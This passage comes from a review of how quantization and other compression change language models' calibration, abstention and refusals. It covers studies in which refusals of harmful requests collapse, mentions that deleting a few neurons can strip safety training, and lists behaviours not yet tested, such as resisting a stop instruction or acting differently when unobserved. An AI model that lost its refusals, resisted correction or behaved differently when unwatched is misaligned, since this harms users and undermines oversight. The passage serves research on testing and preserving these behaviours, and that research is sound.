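The subjects come in the same order at both precisions, and the average differs by only about one point. Cacioli therefore attributes the shifts in M-ratio to the division used to calculate it, not to any loss of self-knowledge. This is probably partly right, because the denominator for arts changed from 0.56 to 0.89. But the numerator also changed, from 0.86 to 0.54, and both estimates are noisy. When Cacioli compared two training methods on the science questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the numerator ran from −0.46 to 0.42. With one model and four broad subjects, the results don't show that quantization rearranged anything,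 and none of the subjects is rare.

The mismatch did cause a practical problem. Cacioli had used the 5-bit version to decide that science needed extra training, but then trained and tested the model at 16 bits, where science was already among the better subjects by the same measure. The training didn't help.

### Image models

Quantization sometimes improves calibration. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) studied ten models that match images with captions but don't generate text. In 20,160 tests of 8-bit versions, calibration error fell in nearly 40%, and accuracy also improved in 8.5%.

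Models trained on carefully selected data often became better calibrated, while the calibration error of those trained on noisy web data rose by 49%. Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that the noise from rounding reduces overconfidence, but they also report that the models trained on selected data were underconfident before compression. An underconfident model can become better calibrated simply because its accuracy falls. If it is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 60%, a fall in accuracy to 65% halves the gap, provided its confidence stays the same. Falling accuracy can't explain the tests in which accuracy and calibration both improved.

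Much of the damage was easy to repair. These models multiply all their matching scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, and quantization can make the original value unsuitable. After the researchers retuned that number on a small set of captioned images, the quantized models had an average calibration error of 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals. However, the originals were not retuned, so the improvement may come from retuning rather than quantization. Retuning also can't recover correct answers lost in quantization, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

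A low calibration error can also hide serious damage. Ferdous (2026) found this in *Bigger or Cheaper?* with Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Ferdous tested three versions of the model on 100 photos of food, both clean and with six kinds of degradation, such as blur and glare, at three levels of severity. Ferdous prompted each version to give an answer on one line and a confidence from 0 to 100 on the next.

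| | 2 billion parameters, 16 bits | 2 billion, 4 bits | 7 billion, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Discrimination, token probabilities | 95% | 80% | 98% |
| Replies that stated a confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| Discrimination, stated confidence | 56% | 61% | 69% |

Quantizing the small model lowered its accuracy by only 1.6 points, but its token probabilities became much less useful for identifying its mistakes. The model also stopped stating a confidence in about a third of its replies, often writing only the name of the dish. Calibration error did not reveal these problems, since it was between 1 and 7 points for every version and both kinds of confidence. At 16 bits, the small model's stated confidence had a calibration error of only 1.1 points, yet it distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

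The missing confidence statements could mean that the quantized model lost a seldom-used behaviour before a main ability, or it may have become worse at following a two-line format, whatever the second line was for. The loss of discrimination fits the theory less well, because the model computes those probabilities every time it answers. Both results come from one small model tested on the same 100 photos under different conditions, with an average of only about ten mistakes per condition.

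### Confidence in lost answers

Confidence matters most when compression has turned a right answer into a wrong one. Wu and colleagues, who compared popular and obscure facts in PopQA, also measured how confident the compressed models were in these new mistakes. The table covers three mild forms of compression applied to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Compression | Right answers lost | Median confidence, obscure subjects | Middle group | Popular subjects |
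|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 22.3% | 50% | 56% | 60% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 22.6% | 51% | 53% | 59% |
| 5% of layers removed | 35.0% | 46% | 49% | 51% |

The losses of right answers are much larger than the changes in overall accuracy, because compressed models also get some questions right that the originals got wrong. The losses varied widely between models and methods, ranging from 7.5% to 56.5% of the originals' right answers at each method's mildest setting across the three models tested.

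A median confidence of 50–60% in wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean that a model is overconfident. Before measuring confidence, Wu and colleagues adjusted it for each model using a fifth of the questions, so that, for example, about 60 of every 100 answers with 60% confidence would be right and about 40 wrong. The lost answers also come from questions that the original model got right, which tend to be easier than average, so one would expect fairly high confidence in them.

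These figures are still a problem for anyone who relies on confidence to catch such mistakes. The original Llama answered only 26% of PopQA questions correctly, so an answer with a confidence of 55% seems much more likely to be correct than most. A system that withheld every answer with a confidence below 50% would still have let through at least half of the 4-bit version's new mistakes.

Llama was more confident in its new mistakes about popular subjects than in those about obscure ones, but this wasn't a general rule. Of the 105 combinations of model and compression setting, 55 showed this pattern on PopQA, about what chance would give, and 78 showed it on the Head-to-Tail questions. There is little sign here that models are especially overconfident about the rare facts they lose.

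Calibration error fell in 100 of the 105 combinations on PopQA, but some of the largest improvements occurred in models that had stopped working, so a lower error does not always mean a more reliable model. Suppose severe compression ruins the model from the two-bin example, so that it gets 1 answer in 100 right and has 3% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error falls from 11 points to 2 because its confidence is now almost as low as its accuracy. Llama came close to this at 2 bits with GPTQ, when its accuracy was about 1% and its median confidence in lost answers about obscure subjects was 3%.

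### Recalibrating at the new precision

A developer can limit errors by having the system withhold any answer whose confidence is below a cutoff. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, chose such cutoffs for school science questions. They tried 100 cutoffs on questions with known answers and calculated an upper limit, with 95% confidence, for the error rate among the answers that passed. They then picked the lowest cutoff for which this limit was at most 10%.

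They repeated the procedure from scratch for each precision. The table shows the change from 16 bits to 4:

| Model | Accuracy if it answers everything | Questions answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 87.4% → 84.6% | 84.9% → 75.6% | 7.0% → 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.4% → 79.3% | 69.5% → 61.8% | 6.7% → 6.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.7% → 74.1% | 29.4% → 5.8% | 5.4% → 2.5% |

The average error rate stayed below 10% in every case, but the quantized models answered fewer questions. Gemma lost less than 4 points of accuracy, yet the share of questions it answered fell from 29% to 6%, because its confidence had become less reliable at predicting which answers were right.

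The guarantee was also weaker than intended. Error rates should have exceeded 10% in at most 5% of trials, but did so in 8–15% of trials at 4 bits and 9–11% at 16 bits. Quantization didn't cause this excess, which persisted after recalibration. Salem and colleagues attribute it to having only about 586 questions for setting the cutoff.

The study didn't measure what happens if a developer quantizes a model and keeps the old cutoff, but a similar test with a different change suggests this could be risky. After the prompt was changed to ask for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen got 20.3% of its answers wrong under the old cutoff. A new cutoff reduced this to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

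A single cutoff for all questions gives little protection on rare or difficult topics. In another test at full precision, Salem and colleagues set the cutoff using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. Qwen's error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. Separate cutoffs for each level of difficulty prevented this, but they require enough examples of each kind. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has a 4.7% chance of getting 29 questions in a row right, so a developer needs at least 29 answered questions on a topic, all correct, to rule out a 10% error rate with 95% confidence. That many may be hard to collect for an obscure topic or a minority language.

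### Saying "I don't know"

The surrounding system applies a cutoff of this kind, withholding the answer whatever the model wrote. Whether compressed models themselves still recognize questions they can't answer is a separate question. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*. They gave eight models short passages with questions, some of which the passage didn't answer, and compared the probabilities each model gave to two options, answerable and unanswerable. They then quantized the models to 4 bits with GPTQ, using different sample texts, and counted how often each quantized version chose the same option as the original.

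| Sample text for GPTQ | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 74% |
| General web text | 76% |
| Randomly chosen questions | 83% |
| 96 doubtful questions and 32 ordinary texts | 85% |
| 128 doubtful questions | 81% |

The doubtful questions were those where the original model's top two options had nearly equal probabilities. Including them in the sample helped, but most of the improvement over Wikipedia articles came from using questions of any kind. Some of the damage seems to come from what the sample leaves out, as with Hausa after quantization with an English sample. Agreement was 84–86% with every sample when using AWQ, which was also less sensitive to the choice of language.

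Much of the disagreement comes from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Excluding it raises agreement with the best sample from 85% to 94%, which means that it matched its original on only about a quarter of the questions. The other seven models changed modestly. Agreement doesn't show whether the quantized models became too willing or too reluctant to answer, and Yang and colleagues report that the direction varied between models. Choosing between two listed options also differs from volunteering "I don't know" when it isn't listed.

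Smaller models might also be worse at abstaining because they never learned it as well. Testing this requires separating abstention from knowledge, since a small model has more occasions to say "I don't know". One way is to look only at questions that a model doesn't answer correctly and calculate how often it abstains:

abstention rate = "don't know" answers / ("don't know" answers + wrong answers)

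In this invented example, the small model abstains more often overall but less reliably when it needs to:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 60% | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Small | 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

Ferdous compared two sizes of model within one family, but used an external confidence cutoff instead of the models' own abstentions. The cutoff let each 4-bit model answer 90% of the clean photos. On photos with severe glare, the larger model's confidence fell, and it answered only 44% of them, all correctly. The smaller model answered 65%, and its wrong answers amounted to 12% of all the photos. This suggests that smaller models' probabilities reflect uncertainty less well, though a single pair of models can't establish it.

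Published abstention rates within a model family are also hard to compare because developers may train small and large models differently. A gap as large as the one Li found in how often two Claude models declined to answer could easily hide an effect of size. Comparing one model's abstention rate before and after quantization would avoid this problem, because both versions have had the same post-training.

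## What this means for testing and preserving alignment

Compression becomes an alignment problem if it removes safe behaviour and nobody notices before people start using the model. The argument that this could easily happen has four premises:

- Some safety behaviour is seldom exercised.
- Seldom-exercised behaviour is fragile under compression.
- Average scores don't show its loss.
- People widely use compressed models.

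### Evidence for each premise

Safety behaviour seems to be rare in both use and training. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude models strongly resisted the user in only 3% of the conversations they analysed. Beam learned to refuse from a separate teacher model trained for safety and alignment. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, safety examples made up 1.6% of that teacher's fine-tuning data and 5% of its reinforcement learning mix. But a model that rarely refuses may still use the underlying ability all the time, if it has to judge whether each request is harmful before answering.

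There is much less evidence that rare use makes behaviour fragile. Kadadekar found large falls in refusals after quantization, but other researchers found small falls or slight rises, and nobody has shown that rarity was the cause. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) covers a different kind of rounding, applied to a model's working memory of the conversation instead of its weights. These are the refusal rates on 520 harmful requests:

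| Model | Original | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 93.8% | 91.9% | 47.7% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 40.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% |

At 3 bits, DeepSeek lost about half its refusals while Llama refused slightly more often, a difference that rarity of use can't explain. The drops in refusal rates at 2 bits are hard to interpret on their own, because a model also refuses less if it produces gibberish.

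Mistral's results show how an average can hide a loss. Its refusal rate barely changed at 3 bits, but it complied with 17.1% of the requests it had originally refused, or about 56 requests. About 58 new refusals offset these in the average. Randomness in the answers probably wasn't the main reason, since only 2.7% of refusals switched to compliance at 8 bits.

Average scores can still help developers choose a quantization method. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, report results for six existing methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Methods with lower perplexity had higher safety scores, with one small exception, even though the paper argues that perplexity is not a reliable guide to safety under quantization. The method with the lowest perplexity was also the safest of the six, but its safety score was still 5 points below the original model's.

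There is strong evidence that people use compressed models. *Diagnosing FP4 inference* (2026) describes 4-bit formats as ready for large-scale use, although no single recipe suits every model. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) tested official 8-bit releases from Meta and the Qwen team. Reflection serves its model Beam in a 4-bit version that takes up about 274 gigabytes instead of 934. In one speed test, this version produced six times as many tokens per chip as the 16-bit version when each user received 50 tokens a second.

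But none of these sources measures how many people use the 2-bit and 3-bit versions, which tend to be the most damaged. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found no measurable loss in five models at 8 bits, including in how often they refused harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, the damage depended on the model.

The argument requires all four premises to hold for the same model. This is most likely for small models that people convert to low precision themselves and check only for fluent answers. The argument is weaker for a large model whose developer compresses it carefully and then tests its refusals.

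### Good conduct as a general disposition

On another view, refusals come from a general disposition to be careful, honest and considerate, rather than from a separate skill. On this view, post-training gives the model that disposition, which shapes most of its answers even though it rarely leads to a refusal.

If refusals are a separate, rarely used skill, compression could remove them while the model stays honest and tactful in everyday conversation, and other rarely used behaviours should also disappear early. If refusals instead come from a general disposition, they should weaken together with honesty and tact, and a compression method that preserves ordinary conversation should preserve refusals too.

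Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) report a result in *Addition by Subtraction* that fits the disposition view. They trained four models to refuse more robustly, and the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, rose by 9 to 14 percentage points. This isn't conclusive, because safety training may just make a model more cautious, which helps on that test.

They also cite work suggesting a third explanation, that refusals might be fragile because they depend on a few neurons, however often the model uses them. Attackers can remove much of a model's safety training by deleting 1–5% of its neurons, with little effect on its general ability. Dependence on a few neurons would also explain why models and compression methods differ so much. This work doesn't rule out a general disposition, because the attacks were judged by their effect on ability, and a model can stay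 capable while becoming less honest.

Kadadekar's worst cases, in which refusals collapsed while quality scores held steady, are consistent with refusal being a separate skill or depending on few neurons. They count against the disposition view only if the quality scores measured conduct, and similarity to a reference answer measures conduct poorly. A better test would track refusals, honesty and tact in the same model as its precision is reduced.

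### What developers test

Reflection tested Beam's refusals at each precision it released:

| Version | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| 8 bits | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| 4 bits | 88.5% | 82.1% |

The company's headline safety figure, 88.9%, was measured on the 16-bit version, but the company serves the 4-bit version. The difference between the two versions' scores is negligible in this case. However, the totals combine all kinds of harm, so a change in one area could go unnoticed.

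Beam's refusals survived even though the calibration data for its 4-bit version came mostly from software engineering sessions. This suggests that calibrating on data with few refusals doesn't always damage a model's refusals. But Reflection quantized only part of the network, and its method adjusted only the scale used to round each small block of weights. GPTQ adjusts the weights themselves, so it has more opportunity to damage behaviour missing from the calibration data.

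A developer can also build low precision into training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models that went through post-training with most of their weights at 4.25 bits. OpenAI released the models at the same precision at which they had learned to refuse, so there was no rounding step in between that could have undone that training. This doesn't protect them if someone else compresses them further.

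OpenAI tested the two sizes separately. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller has 21 billion.

| Test | Larger model | Smaller model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to difficult requests, average of 11 categories | 88.2% | 84.8% | 96% |
| Keeping to a developer's ban on a phrase when users try to get around it | 90.9% | 66.1% | 73% |
| Exam questions in French | 84.6% | 80.2% | 93%, corrected for guessing |
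| Exam questions in Yoruba | 62.4% | 50.1% | 67%, corrected for guessing |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 16.8% | 6.7% | 40% |

The results for facts and languages fit the claim that models trained with less capacity learn fewer rare things. But the smaller model kept nearly all of the safe answers, which doesn't fit that pattern. In the category with the largest gap, though, 13.4% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 3.3% of the larger model's.

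Expressions of doubt show no clear pattern. The larger model abstained on 6% of the SimpleQA questions it didn't answer correctly, and the smaller one on 2%. On a set of questions about people, the figures were 30% and 37%.

Counting refusals can also miss that a smaller model has learned to refuse but is worse at judging when to do so. When Reflection increased the size of Beam's safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, using the same training data, the teacher wrongly refused harmless requests about half as often. It also refused slightly fewer harmful requests.

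A developer's safety tests don't cover compressed versions of its model that other people make. For one of the models in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, the testers used an 8-bit version from the chipmaker AMD because they found no official one from Meta. Anyone who publishes or deploys such a version would need to repeat the safety tests.

### How many prompts a test needs

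Suppose a compressed model fails on one in 1,000 relevant prompts. If failures are independent, the chance that a test of *n* prompts finds none is

0.999ⁿ

With 100 prompts this is 0.905, so the test misses the problem about 90% of the time. With the 520 harmful requests in the working-memory experiments, it would miss it 59% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs

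*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000 prompts

These prompts all have to call for the behaviour. If only 3% of ordinary conversations called for it, the tester would need about 100,000 conversations to find enough. Nearly identical prompts add less evidence, because a model that handles one will probably handle the others.

Showing that compression made a failure more common takes far more prompts when the failure is rare. If the original model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the compressed version fails twice, testing each on 3,000 prompts would produce about three failures from the original and six from the compressed version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By a standard calculation, the tester would need about 23,500 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

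The automated judge also has to be accurate. If it wrongly marks one safe answer in 100 as unsafe, a test of 3,000 prompts will produce about 30 false alarms and three real failures. People can check the flagged answers by hand, but this won't reveal any real failures the judge marked as safe.

Testers can learn more from the same number of prompts by comparing the original and compressed models' answers to each one. For Mistral at 3 bits, this would reveal 56 lost refusals where the averages show no loss. Testers can also focus on requests that the original model only just refuses, since a small change is most likely to reverse those refusals. That would find problems sooner, but it wouldn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use.

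### Repairing refusals after quantization

Chen and colleagues, who found large drops in refusals in quantized versions of Llama 2, developed a repair called Q-resafe. They give the same prompts to the original and quantized models, then train the quantized model to raise the probability of the original's answers relative to its own. To limit side effects, they update only the weights estimated to affect the model's answers most. They round the changes to the same low precision as the rest of the model.

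| Share of weights updated | Successful attacks | Computing time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 hours |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 hours |
| All | 1.6% | 2.1 hours |

The chat-quality score rose from 6.4 to 7.1 at the 60% setting, so the repair didn't make ordinary answers worse. Selecting weights mainly saves time. In another comparison, ordinary preference training and Q-resafe both reduced successful attacks to 2.4%, but ordinary preference training took 3.8 hours, compared with 1.2 for Q-resafe.

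The prompts in the table's experiment came from a collection of harmless conversations. If refusing were an entirely separate skill, training on such conversations shouldn't have restored it so well. The result fits the disposition view better, although training a damaged model to copy its original could also restore many unrelated behaviours at once.

The 42.2% starting rate apparently comes from a quantization method that includes fine-tuning, so much of what Q-resafe repaired may have been damage from fine-tuning. For AWQ, which doesn't fine-tune the model, Chen and colleagues instead kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. Attacks then succeeded 30.6% of the time, compared with 37.1% for ordinary 4-bit AWQ and 29.8% for the original model under the same test conditions. If they used their default setting, which keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits, the average would be 11.2 bits per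 weight, and the model would lose more than half of the memory saving from 4-bit quantization. They tested only two models, both with about 7 billion parameters.

### Protecting alignment during quantization

Wee and colleagues try to prevent the damage while quantizing the model. Their method builds on a common technique that rescales and rotates a model's weights before rounding them. Matching changes elsewhere in the network cancel these out, so the unrounded model gives the same answers as before, but rounding does less harm. Existing methods choose the changes that keep the quantized model's output closest to the original's. Wee and colleagues add a second aim:

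loss = distance from the chat model − 0.75 × distance from the base model

Minimizing this loss pulls the quantized model's behaviour towards that of the chat model and away from that of the base model, the version before post-training. The loss measures distance from the base model over only the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two models at each point in the text. Without such a restriction, a slightly stronger push away from the base model raised perplexity to 69,031, making the quantized model useless.

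The tests of the method used 4 bits for both the weights and the values passed between layers. The safety score is accuracy on questions about safety, so it doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Best existing method | With the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

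For Llama 3.1, the added term recovered about half of the loss. Perplexity rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.41. Quantizing also takes slightly longer, at 26 minutes instead of 22 for Llama 2 7B. But the method needs the base model, which developers don't always release, and Wee and colleagues tested it only on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

The gain for Llama 3.1 may also be partly luck. The safety score was 58.4 with 10 tokens in the second distance, 57.4 with 50, 59.1 with 100 and 60.1 with 500. The final settings appear to have been chosen using the same test, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

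### Spreading safety across more weights

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's method changes the model before compression. They compare the model's activity on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, to find the neurons that respond most differently. They then switch these neurons off in stages, starting with the most important, while training the model to prefer safe answers, so it has to learn to use other neurons to refuse. Afterwards they switch the original neurons back on, which gives the model more than one way to recognize a harmful request.

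They tested the result by searching for safety neurons again and deleting them. The scores run from 0, for refusals and useless answers, to 1, for detailed harmful help:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 | 0.33 |

Part of the improvement came from the extra safety training itself. In Gemma, the same training lowered the score to 0.52 with no neurons switched off and to 0.50 with random neurons switched off. The models also became more resistant to disguised harmful requests. Llama 3 8B complied with 18% of them, down from 48%.

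The training set had only 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers, plus up to 1,000 examples to preserve ordinary behaviour. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 4% in Gemma and stayed level or fell in the other models. The largest fall on any test of general ability was 3.7 points. The training also requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory.

Nobody has tested whether these models keep their refusals after quantization, which slightly changes nearly every weight instead of deleting chosen neurons. If refusals fail because of a few bad rounding errors in important neurons, having other neurons as a backup should help, but if rounding weakens the signal for refusal throughout the network, the backup may weaken too. Quantizing the models from before and after this training and comparing their refusals would be a simple test.

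### Untested behaviours

Refusals are the easiest safety behaviour to test because a single prompt and answer are usually enough. There seems to be no published evidence on how compression affects several behaviours that matter at least as much for alignment:

- staying honest when a user insists on a false answer or rewards flattery
- accepting correction, including an instruction to stop in the middle of a task
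- admitting a mistake that nobody else has noticed
- behaving the same way whether or not anyone seems to be watching

TruthfulQA isn't enough to test honesty, because a model can reject a common misconception in a single answer and still give in when a user argues. A direct test would use questions that the original and compressed models both answer correctly with similar confidence, tell each model that it is wrong, and count how often it changes its answer. Confidence needs to be similar because compression can weaken a model's knowledge of a fact, which is a legitimate reason for it to be less sure.

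OpenAI's phrase test is somewhat related to accepting correction, since it measures whether a model puts a developer's instructions above a user's. The smaller model did much worse than the larger one, but the two were trained separately, and a model could put developers' instructions first and still resist being stopped. A more direct test would give the original and compressed versions of a model the same half-finished task, tell both to stop, and check what they do next. Each trial could take many steps, so running 3,000 of them would cost far more than sending 3,000 harmful requests.
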